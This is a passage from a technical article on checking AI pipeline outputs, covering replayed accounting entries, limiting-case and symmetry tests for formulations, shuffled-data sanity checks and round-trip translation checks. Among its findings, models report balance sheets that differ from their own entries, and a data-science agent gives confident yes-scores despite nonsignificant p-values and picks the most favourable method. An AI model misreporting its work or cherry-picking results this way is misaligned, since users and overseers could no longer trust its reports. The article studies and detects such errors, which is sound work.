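| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

Four of the six models often wrote entries that led to the right sheet and then reported a different one. A verifier can detect this without knowing the right sheet by replaying the entries and comparing the result with the reported sheet. This check would expose many of DeepSeek Chat's errors. The models were small or older than today's best, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, so newer models may add up their own entries more reliably.

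The comparison can also help models correct their sheets. Tumpati and colleagues told three of the models how far each section of their reported sheet was from the replayed one, without revealing any correct figures, and let them revise once. The share of correct sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. Prompts that asked Gemini 3 Flash to check its own work changed its score by at most 2.5 points. A pipeline could also publish the replayed sheet, since ordinary code can add up the entries. But it would then have no second sheet to compare, and for five of the six models more than half of the replayed sheets were wrong.

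A sheet can balance and match its entries but still be wrong because the entries themselves are wrong. GPT-5's reported sheets were right about as often as its replayed ones, but more than half were wrong. Grok-4.3 had only a small gap between reported and replayed sheets because it wrote so few entries, and its sheets included only what it had recorded. Entries with the right accounts and amounts can also cite the wrong documents, which checking the balance can't detect. In a smaller set of cases, 52% of such entries by Gemini 3 Flash had this error.

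Asking models to fix a balance also made them worse at recognising cases in which the documents contradicted each other and no valid sheet existed. The share of these cases identified correctly fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen and 13 for Gemini, though Gemini's drop could be chance. The feedback concerned only the difference between the two sheets, so it encouraged the models to reconcile figures that they should have rejected. A pipeline should therefore test the documents for contradictions before it sends back any differences. Once it has the figures, ordinary code can do part of this, such as checking that an invoice's subtotal and tax add up to its stated total. The six models correctly identified only 60% of the cases in which they didn't.

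## Limiting cases, directions of change and symmetries

The pool's energy balance doesn't detect the vapour-pressure error, but a verifier can expose it by rerunning the pipeline with different inputs. The verifier can set an input to a value where the answer is obvious, change an input and check whether the answer rises or falls, or swap two items that play the same role.

When the room is so humid that the vapour pressure of the air equals that at the water surface, the bill must be zero. The pipeline that does not subtract the vapour pressure of the air still returns about 114,000 euros. To test the direction of change, the verifier can raise the boiler's efficiency from 0.85 to 0.95, which must lower the bill. To test symmetry, it can swap the pool's length and width, which must leave the bill unchanged.

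| Pipeline | Equal vapour pressures | Efficiency raised to 0.95 | Length and width swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Zero | Falls from 43,800 to about 39,200 euros | No change |
| Unit slip | Zero | Falls | No change |
| Days used for hours | Zero | Falls | No change |
| Boiler efficiency left out | Zero | **Stays at 37,230 euros** | No change |
| Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted | **Stays at about 114,000 euros** | Falls | No change |

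The two results in bold reveal errors. The unit slip and the use of days instead of hours pass every check, because zero times a constant is still zero and a bill that should fall still does.

These tests check the pipeline's method rather than its answer. A pipeline that always uses a typical evaporation rate of 0.2 kg per square metre per hour would fail the humidity test, even though its bill for this pool is about right. The failure shows that the pipeline doesn't account for humidity, which affects evaporation.

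If the pipeline has produced a formula or a program, the verifier should rerun only that, because doing so is fast and gives the same result every time.

The builder should also choose the limiting cases in advance. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) describes analysing special cases as a common strategy in physics, and reports that language models of the time could do this when told to but were poor at finding useful cases themselves.

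### Directions and rates of change

Directional tests also work for questions about rules, such as how much tax someone owes. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes using language models to write tax software from American tax documents. The tests of that software include the requirements that a higher income must not lead to a lower tax and that a blind taxpayer must not owe more than an otherwise identical taxpayer who isn't blind.

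A program can pass a test of the direction of change and still be wrong. In one example, a single taxpayer pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on income from there to $47,150, so the tax on $20,000 is $2,168. A program that charges 12% on all income returns $2,400, but it passes a test that checks only whether tax rises with income.

Comparing rates of change exposes this error. An extra $1,000 of income should add $100 of tax below the boundary and $120 above it, but the faulty program adds $120 in both places. The comparison has to cover both sides of the boundary, because the faulty program's rate is correct within the 12% bracket.

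Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also saw a language model tax a person's whole income at the rate of the highest bracket it reached. The tax then jumps by $232 when income rises from $11,600 to $11,601. This passes the directional test because the tax rises with income, but the increase is far too large for one extra dollar.

### The right cost from a faulty formulation

Suppose 100 people need transport. Five vans are available, which seat 10 and cost $10 each, and two buses, which seat 40 and cost $30 each. What is the lowest possible cost?

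A pipeline might have a language model write this problem as an optimisation model, or formulation, which lists the quantities to choose, the cost to minimise and the constraints on the plan. An ordinary program called a solver then finds the cheapest plan. In this example, the cheapest plan is two buses and two vans, which provide exactly 100 seats for $80.

Now suppose the formulation omits the limit of two buses. Three buses would cost $90, so the cheapest plan is still two buses and two vans. Because the answer is still $80, no check on that number can reveal the omission.

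Raising the number of people to 1,000 does reveal the omission. The whole fleet has 5 × 10 + 2 × 40 = 130 seats, so the correct formulation has no solution, while the faulty one returns a plan with 25 buses for $750. The omission matters to anyone who reuses the formulation for even a slightly larger group. With 120 people, the correct cost is $100, but the faulty formulation returns a plan with three buses for $90.

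Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed a set of tests for formulations like this one. The tests start from a table of every number in the question and its role:

| Quantity | Value | Role | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to carry | 100 | Requirement | The whole plan |
| Vans available | 5 | Capacity | Vans |
| Buses available | 2 | Capacity | Buses |
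| Seats per van | 10 | Rate | Vans |
| Seats per bus | 40 | Rate | Buses |
| Price per van | $10 | Cost | Vans |
| Price per bus | $30 | Cost | Buses |

The other two roles are reward (such as the profit per item) and ratio (such as a minimum share of the total). The table also records whether the question calls for a minimum or a maximum, and the verifier compares this directly with the formulation. Filling in the table requires reading the question but not solving it.

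The roles determine how a correct formulation must respond when the numbers change. These are the tests for a problem that minimises cost:

| Test | Change | Required result | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise or lower one quantity | The cost moves the way the role dictates, or stays the same | No negative amounts in the plan |
| Curvature | Move a capacity or requirement up and down by equal steps | The middle cost is at most the average of the outer two | All three cases have a solution, and the plan may use fractions |
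| Crush | Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge value | No solution | A declared correct structure has no solution either |
| Prohibitive limit | Make one item extremely expensive | The same cost as when the item is banned | A solution exists without the item |
| Annihilation | Set all requirements to zero | A cost of exactly zero | The objective contains only costs, with no fixed charge, and doing nothing is allowed |
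| Exchange | Swap all the numbers belonging to two items | The same cost | The two items play the same role throughout |

The preconditions matter even in this small example. If the plan must use whole vehicles, carrying 60, 70 and 80 people costs $50, $60 and $60. The middle cost is above $55, the average of the outer two, so the curvature test would reject a correct formulation. If the plan may use fractions of a vehicle, the costs are $45, $52.50 and $60, and the formulation passes.

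### Why a violation proves a fault

Raising a capacity, such as the number of buses available, keeps every earlier plan possible and may allow new ones, so the lowest cost cannot rise. If it does, the formulation isn't using that number as a capacity. Raising a requirement rules out plans, and raising a price makes every plan cost at least as much as before, so in both cases the lowest cost cannot fall.

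The crush test needs a declared structure, a trusted statement of which constraints the problem contains. If no plan for 1,000 people satisfies these constraints, a formulation with the same constraints has no solution either.

Li and Hai prove that each test is sound when its precondition holds, so a violation then proves that the formulation is inconsistent with the roles in the table. The computer version of the prohibitive-limit test also assumes that the question's own prices do not differ by enormous factors. If they do, the test can go wrong, because it uses just two very high prices to check that the cost is approaching the cost without the item.

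Four additional tests don't use the roles. In one, tripling every price must triple the cost. These tests can catch a program that misreads the solver's output, but not a missing constraint, because a formulation without the constraint obeys the same laws.

An alternative check flags any quantity that seems to have no effect. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cuts each capacity to a thousandth of its value or multiplies each demand by 100. If the optimal cost changes by less than 5%, it treats the corresponding constraint as probably missing and prompts a language model to repair the formulation.

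This catches the missing bus limit, but it also flags correct formulations. If only 40 people have to travel, one bus carries them for $30. Cutting the number of vans almost to zero doesn't change the cost, so the tester reports that the van limit is missing. Li and Hai prove that every threshold above zero flags some correct formulations, and that a threshold of zero never flags anything.

### Results on reference formulations

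Li and Hai tested both approaches on 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a public collection of word problems with human-written solutions. Their own tests flagged none, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%. Their version of ReLoop's threshold tester flagged 54.9%, but they had rebuilt only the detector. ReLoop also undoes repairs that change the cost by more than 4%.

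They then planted 6,947 single errors of eleven kinds. The threshold tester flags more than half of all formulations whether or not they contain an error, so the last column should be interpreted with caution.

| Planted error | Caught with a declared structure | Caught without one | Flagged by the threshold tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum confused | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
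| Limit fixed in the code | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Cost left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Other number fixed in the code | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| One quantity 10 times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Numbers of two items mixed up | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| All costs doubled | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
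| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

With a declared structure, the tests caught 56.1% of the 3,361 errors in what Li and Hai call the core classes: confused minimum and maximum, reversed constraints, omitted constraints, swapped limits and omitted costs. For five kinds of error, Li and Hai also separated the cases by whether the relevant precondition held. The tests caught 70.0% of the errors when it held and 23.5% when it didn't. They caught all 270 omitted constraints for which the precondition held.

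The tests could in principle detect 1,321 errors that, like the missing bus limit, left the optimal value unchanged. Comparing the answer with a perfect answer key would miss all of them, but the tests caught 40.4%.

A full audit took about 25 solver calls and 14 milliseconds per formulation, so there is little reason to skip the tests where they apply.

### Errors that the tests cannot see

A formulation that gets a single quantity wrong by a constant factor can pass every test that changes one quantity at a time. Suppose it multiplies the price of a bus by 10. If v(t) is the correct cost when a bus costs t dollars, the faulty formulation returns v(10t). It passes a test of direction because if v never falls as t rises, neither does v(10t). It also passes a test at an extremely high price, because the price is still extremely high after multiplying by 10.

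Swapping all the numbers for vans and buses can expose this error. The faulty formulation charges $300 per bus, so its cost for 100 people is $620 instead of $80. After the swap, vans have 40 seats and cost $30, with 2 available, while buses have 10 seats and cost $10, with 5 available. Only the names have changed, so the cost should stay the same. But the formulation still multiplies the price of whatever is labeled a bus by 10, so it returns $60 + $200 = $260. The change from $620 to $260 proves that something is wrong.

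In Li and Hai's experiment, the exchange test caught nearly all the detected errors of this kind. The test needs two items with matching roles, and it can't reveal an error if the affected numbers are equal. If vans and buses cost the same, swapping their prices changes nothing. The pool has no second item to swap with, so the unit error still goes undetected.

If every price is wrong by the same factor, no test in the set can detect the error. Li and Hai call it harmless because the cheapest plan stays the same. That is reasonable if the pipeline's answer is the plan, but a pipeline that reports the cost could give $800 instead of $80, so it also needs a check on the cost's absolute size.

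The tests also miss any extra constraint that doesn't affect the plan at the values tried. In the bus example, they would all miss a ban on hiring more than 30 buses, since even a demand of 1,000 doesn't require that many. More extreme inputs can reveal some of these constraints, but any finite set of inputs leaves others untested.

### Without a declared structure

In everyday use, no one has a trusted list of the constraints. Li and Hai therefore used one language-model call to extract the table of quantities and another to write the formulation, which could refer to the quantities only by label. The verifier then checked the preconditions on the formulation itself.

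On the planted errors, this lowered overall detection from 44.5% to 29.2%, still without flagging any correct formulation. Detection of omitted constraints fell to zero. The formulation without a bus limit has a solution for 1,000 people, and the verifier has to skip the crush test because it can't tell from the formulation that there should be no solution.

A builder can restore the test by taking the precondition from the question. For the buses, one line of arithmetic shows that the fleet has only 130 seats. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a more general approach. A program derives formal requirements from the question, links each to its supporting text, and checks the formulation against them. This can expose an omission shared by the written mathematics and the solver code.

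Tests can still detect some errors without a declared structure, as a more complicated example shows. Li and Hai had a language model formulate the problem of which of three depots a bakery should open and how it should ship its crates. They then swapped one depot's capacity, 190 crates, with one store's requirement, 110. The tests exposed the swap, because raising the supposed capacity left the problem with no solution and raising the supposed requirement lowered the cost. But when they deleted the rule that a closed depot can't ship, every test still passed, even though the cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150.

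The extracted table can also be wrong, and then the tests flag formulations that are right. Li and Hai examined 562 formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, that had the correct optimal value. The tests flagged 155:

- 5 used a quantity in the wrong role, as the tests had indicated.
- 31 had some other fault that happened not to affect the value.
- 119 were faithful to the question, and the mistake was in the table. For instance, the extractor had labelled a rate per unit as a requirement.

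So about a fifth of these formulations were flagged wrongly. Each test is sound relative to its table, but an alarm proves only that the table and the formulation disagree, and either could be wrong.

A validity gate removed most of these alarms. It skips a test if the formulation uses the number in a place that contradicts its supposed role. Flags on formulations with the correct value fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong formulations caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%. A pipeline could use the gated tests for automatic decisions and the full set when a person can review the alarms.

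### Symmetries and several correct answers

Swaps and relabellings also apply to neural networks that imitate solvers. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) tests such networks on power grids and delivery routes. Renumbering a grid's connection points doesn't change the grid, so the predicted settings should change only in their numbering. In a standard grid with 14 points, renumbering changed one prediction of GridSFM-Open, a network for power grids, by about 30,000 times the tolerance. Copies with random weights failed nearly the same tests, so training isn't needed to cause the failures.

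Another network, POMO, plans a tour through a set of cities. Rotating or reflecting the map shouldn't affect the length of its tour, but it did in 12.7% of tests with 20 cities and 89.5% of those with 100.

When two runs disagree, at least one may be wrong, but a problem can have several correct answers. Nair and colleagues show how much a disagreement proves. Suppose that two predictions differ by δ and that correct answers differ from each other by at most D. Then at least one prediction is off by

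(δ − D) / 2

or more. If a predicted generator setting changes by 30 units and correct settings vary by up to 4, one prediction is at least 13 units from any correct one.

If two valid tours of the same cities differ by 8 km, the longer one is at least 8 km longer than the shortest possible tour. A verifier should compare the tours' lengths rather than the order of the cities, since different orders can be equally short.

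Such tests also need preconditions and tolerances. Adding a city halfway along one leg of the best tour should leave the tour's length unchanged, but the solver rounds distances to whole numbers, so the length can change. Nair and colleagues had to discard 31% to 42% of these tests because they couldn't confirm that the rule still held. In a separate check on power grids, they reran 53 combinations of network and test with more precise arithmetic. In 36 of them, the differences were only rounding errors, which a verifier that required exact equality would have wrongly flagged.

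### Data analysis with the signal removed

Questions about data have a useful limiting case, even though they often have no formula to test. Shuffling each column of a table independently destroys any relationship between the columns, so an analysis that still finds one is responding to noise.

Reading the final report is a poor substitute for this test. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes AI agents that reached different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data after researchers assigned them different personas. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

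Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran the limiting case on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Their agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times as it was and 100 times with the columns shuffled.

Each run also included a change that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. The change added irrelevant columns, gave the columns generic names, shuffled the column names, or began the question with a strong statement that the answer was yes or no. Shuffling the names could arguably mislead a careful analyst too, but the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on every dataset.

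The researchers applied two checks to the scores:

- The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50.
- The Overlap check asks whether the scores on real data differ clearly from those on shuffled data.

If f and g are the two distributions of scores, their overlap is

∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx.

This is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2.

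Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. These are four of them:

| Question | Average on shuffled data | Average on real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
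| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

Failing both checks doesn't mean the agent made a mistake, because the right answer may be no. A verifier should raise an alarm only if the pipeline answered yes. A yes can easily occur by chance, since at least one run on every dataset gave one, including the six datasets that failed a check.

Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the school result as a conclusion that may not come from the data, but the averages suggest that the agent wasn't inventing a relationship from noise, because it usually answered no on the shuffled school data. Its answers on the real data varied widely, and many were as low as its answers on the shuffled data. A single yes from this agent is therefore unreliable, but the relationship may still exist.

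The agent answered yes on some shuffled datasets. In one run on the affairs data, its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, far from significant, but it returned a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several methods and relied on the most favourable result.

Asking the agent how stable its conclusion was didn't help much. A second run of the agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score. The correlation between this estimate and the actual frequency was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

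Two hundred runs per question is expensive, but for 8 of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs usually gave the same verdict. The mortgage question needed about 100 because its average was so close to 50. The checks also depend on chosen thresholds, so they are not sound in the way Li and Hai's are. When the researchers compared the real data with data containing a very weak relationship instead of none, the mortgage dataset and one other no longer passed. The study used one main agent, which may have seen the well-known datasets in training.

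*Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that the shuffled data must go through the entire analysis, including any step that selects among results. Suppose a pipeline runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports the most significant result. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, but a control that reruns only the selected test on shuffled data would estimate the risk at 5%.

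## Round-trip tests

A round-trip test transforms something, reverses the transformation, and compares the result with the original. Checking a division by multiplying is the simplest case. The wrong quotient 875 for 5,223 ÷ 6 passed casting out nines, but it fails this test because 875 × 6 is 5,250.

Substituting a root back into its equation is a round-trip test, and it is easy even when solving the equation is hard. Suppose a rectangle is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 m². Its width x satisfies x² + 3x − 40 = 0, and x = 5 passes the test because 25 + 15 − 40 = 0. But x = −8 also passes, even though a width can't be negative.

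The test also passes if the equation is wrong. If a pipeline mistakenly writes x² − 3x − 40 = 0, it can find x = 8, which satisfies that equation. Putting 8 into the original question exposes the mistake, because a rectangle of 8 by 11 metres has an area of 88 m². The test should therefore check the answer against the original question rather than against an intermediate step.

### The pool backwards

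To work back from the pool's bill, the verifier divides it by the fuel price, multiplies by the boiler's efficiency, and divides by the heat per kilogram, the hours in a year and the pool's area. The result is an evaporation rate in kilograms per square metre per hour, which should match the rate the pipeline started from.

| Pipeline | Rate it started from | Rate recovered from the bill |
|---|---|---|
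| Correct | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unit slip | 0.20 | 200 |
| Days used for hours | 0.20 | 0.0083 |
| Boiler efficiency left out | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted | 0.52 | 0.52 |

This short calculation exposes all three errors in how the components were combined, including the hours error, which went undetected in every rerun with different inputs. But the verifier needs its own constants, because if it used the pipeline's 680 kWh per kilogram, the unit error would cancel out in the reverse calculation.

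Working backward from the bill reproduces the wrong vapour pressure because the error entered before the point where the backward calculation stops. Going back one more step, to the humidity stated in the question, reveals the error. By the ASHRAE formula, a rate of 0.52 implies a humidity of about 4%, not the stated 55%. The correct bill implies 56%, and the small difference comes from rounding the rate to 0.2. The pipeline's own faulty formula can't be used for this check because it doesn't include humidity.

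### A legal rule into logic and back

Translation between English and formulas has no exact inverse, because many English sentences express the same formula and a translator can lose information in either direction. A round-trip test can still work if there is a reliable way to compare the original with the version that comes back.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from the laws of Texas. Each rule went through four steps:

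1. A language model translates the rule into a logical formula, using a fixed vocabulary of terms such as a vehicle's speed.
2. The model, in a fresh call that includes the formula but not the rule, translates the formula back into English.
3. In another fresh call, the model translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver called Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

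The third step turns a comparison of two English texts into a comparison of two formulas, which a solver can decide. Every query took less than a second.

The researchers ran the test with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of rules passed on the first attempt. For the others, a model read the rule, both formulas and the English version, and identified the first translation that had changed the meaning. The system repaired that translation, redid the later ones and tested again, up to three times. For comparison, the researchers also tried starting again from the rule after each failure. The table shows the share of rules that passed in the end.

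| Rules | Translator | No repair | Starting again | Repair with the translator's own diagnosis | Repair with Claude's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair depends on a good diagnosis. GPT-5.2 attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, so it kept redoing nearly everything. This was largely because the researchers had prompted it to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When they prompted it to consider all three together, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. With Claude, targeted repair initially did better than starting again on the wildlife rules, but the advantage disappeared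 when the researchers repeated the experiment.

A higher pass rate doesn't mean more of the formulas are right. Claude attributed 55% to 60% of the faults to the last translation, and repairing that translation doesn't change the first formula, which is the one a pipeline would use.

### What a failed round trip means

To check whether failures reflected a real change of meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small separate language model compare each original rule with its English version. They counted a rule as drifting if the model judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. For GPT-5.2 on traffic rules, 34.6% of failing rules drifted, compared with 13.7% of passing ones. Failing rules had also drifted more often before any repair, 24.1% against 15.1% overall.

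A failure is thus informative, but it is weak evidence against the formula. One of the researchers read 25 rules with their first formulas, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 13 were faithful to their rules, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed, which means most failures in this tiny sample were false alarms. The four unfaithful formulas each had one detail wrong.

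This is expected, because a mistake in any of the three translations can raise an alarm, but only a mistake in the first matters. Suppose each translation is right 90% of the time, independently, and every mistake raises an alarm. The first formula is wrong in 10% of trips. In another 17%, or 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²), it is right but a later translation is wrong. Only 37% of the alarms would then come from a wrong first formula.

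The comparison at the end can also be inconclusive. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had models translate theorem statements between the languages of different proof-checking programs. For translations into one of these languages, Lean, they tested whether the translation and a reference version implied each other. Of 322 translations that Lean accepted as well-formed, 54% passed. The rest either had changed in meaning or were too hard for the test's limited proof search. A verifier that can't distinguish these two cases should record the result as undecided.

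### A wrong version that returns to itself

Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights unless they are on the other side of a divided road, and the first translation drops the exception. The English version made from that formula will then lack the exception, and so will the second formula. The two formulas will match, and the solver won't detect the error because it never compares either of them with the rule.

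Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot, and about 16% of the rules that passed still drifted by their measure. That measure is noisy because the small model sometimes relies on shared words rather than meaning. Comparing the English version with the original rule is still the natural remedy, because it can reveal the missing exception, but a model's comparison of two texts is less certain than the solver's result.

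### A backward step that repairs the error

A round trip can also hide an error, which is an old problem in machine translation. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites early work in which the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly from a bad translation. It also cites a study of 52 people who used back-translation to check text in a language they couldn't read. Back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

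Oksanen measured how often translation errors disappear when the text is translated back. He used operator manuals for farm machinery translated into 24 languages, with 5,332 errors planted in the translations. Some errors changed a number, and others weakened an obligation from "must" to "should". A small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated each faulty text back into English, and a program checked whether the error was still visible.

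The share of weakened obligations that were visible fell from 94% to 30% after Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer. In 62% of cases, the model had restored the original obligation. For example, an Estonian text said that the operator "should" collect used oil, and the model translated this back into English as "must". It had learned the usual wording of such manuals. The model hid 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations in passages close to its training text, and 37% to 49% of those in new passages. After the training, 93% of changed numbers were still visible.

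The model's scores on standard measures of translation quality rose during the same training, so a builder who chose the backward model by those scores would have picked the one that hid more errors. The same risk probably applies when a language model reconstructs a question from a pipeline's answer, because it can fill in the usual wording when the problem is of a familiar kind.

Larger models may be less prone to smoothing over awkward wording when they translate a text back. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated English texts through chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back into English. The texts included idioms and ambiguous sentences chosen because they had caused trouble in older round-trip tests. They report that leading models, when told to translate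 faithfully, reproduced awkward wording from the intermediate versions.

On simpler trips through one language at a time, the ranking of six model variants by round-trip score had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking based on users' ratings. This supports using round trips to compare models, but a verifier has to judge single answers, which is harder. In a comparison of models, errors that vanish or appear on the way back can average out over many texts. Earlier research that Oksanen cites found that round-trip scores tracked human ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences.

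### Hiding the original from the backward step

A model that has seen the original is especially likely to repair an error, because the original shows what the text should say. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern with a tool for checking formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do or what a theorem asserts. One model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the description with the requirement.

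In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification removed the last one instead. The first model described the specification as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the judge detected the contradiction.

The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't score well just by detecting edits. The score is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct specifications accepted. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

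| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Round trip, judge sees only the English texts | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

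The second row is the fairer comparison, because the round-trip judge had the same list. Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the false-alarm rate fell from about 30% to 13%, but the detection rate also fell, from 95.9% to 88.4%.

Part of the gain comes from hiding the requirement from the describing model. When the model could see it, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Detection fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the judge accepted at least as many correct specifications as before, as would be expected if the descriptions echoed the requirement.

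How much the round trip helps depends on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker judge, the version that also shows the judge the specification scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than a single call without the list. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, the same version scored within a point of a single call with the list. A builder with a strong model may gain little from the extra step.

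### When the round trip lost

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested ways to check whether Lean statements matched problems from China's university entrance exam. The round trip translated each statement back into ordinary language and compared its meaning with the original problem. The other method gave a language model the problem and the Lean statement together and had it judge whether they matched. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3.

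They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of a method's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of all true positives that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The round trip had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 score of 0.65. The direct judge had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.85. A third method, which split each problem into its premises and conclusions and had a model rate each one separately, scored 0.92. The paper is unclear about whether a positive verdict means a faithful statement or a faulty one, so the round trip's low recall could mean that it rejected half of the faithful statements or missed half of the faulty ones.

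The two studies used different models, prompts and test sets, so the reversal has no single explanation. Part of the cause may be how the back-translation is compared with the original. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) found that models making this comparison were too sensitive to differences in phrasing. They worked with assertions about Java programs, such as that inserting an item makes a list one longer, and measured how often each method scored a correct formal assertion above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. A direct judge scored 62.2% and a plain round trip 61.0%. Comparing clause by clause raised the round trip to 65.9% with the program's documentation, but only to 61.8% without it.

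Amster and colleagues describe another test on code, in which a system called Clover had a model write a program's description from its formal annotations and compared this with the original description. Clover accepted all 60 correct programs and rejected 40% to 70% of each kind of faulty program.

Amster and colleagues report higher false-alarm rates, even in their best case. On Dafny, their tool caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and flagged 8.3% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 1% of a pipeline's specifications were faulty, only about one in ten flagged specifications would be faulty.

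## Asking a language model whether the final answer is right

A builder can also ask a language model whether the final answer is right. This needs no formula, balance or reverse calculation, so the builder can use it for almost any question. How well it works depends on the model and on what the builder asks.

People use "verification" for four different requests. Suppose the pool's boiler can deliver at most 30 kW. Evaporation removes heat at 42.5 kW, so this boiler can't keep the water warm, and the question of how much it would cost to do so has no valid answer.

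| Request | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solve and report a status | The question | Calculate the yearly bill and report "solved" or "cannot solve". |
| Judge feasibility | The question | Can this boiler replace the heat that the pool loses? |
| Grade a final answer | The question and the bill | Is 43,800 euros the right bill? |
| Review the working | The question, the bill and the calculation | Is any step of this calculation wrong? |

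A model that returns 43,800 euros and "solved" has done the arithmetic correctly but given a wrong reply. The same model might have answered the feasibility question correctly.

### From self-correction to checking

Early results gave builders little reason to trust models as checkers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, first released in 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models did not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites this work for the finding that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. If an error comes from missing knowledge, asking the same model to check its answer can't supply that knowledge.

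Later models are better at correcting errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. Every model tested recovered from some of the errors, but all except DeepSeek's R1 solved noticeably fewer problems than without them.

Outside information still helps a lot. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026), one model criticised another's solutions to three graduate-level problems. DeepSeek-R1 70B's average score rose from 67 to 81 out of 100, but the critic could see a reference solution. A verifier has no such reference, so this result doesn't show how well a model can check answers unaided.

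### Beams beyond collapse

The most detailed test of the first two requests comes from engineering. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked whether models that can calculate a physical limit also reject designs that exceed it. They made 4,860 calls to 12 models in October 2026.

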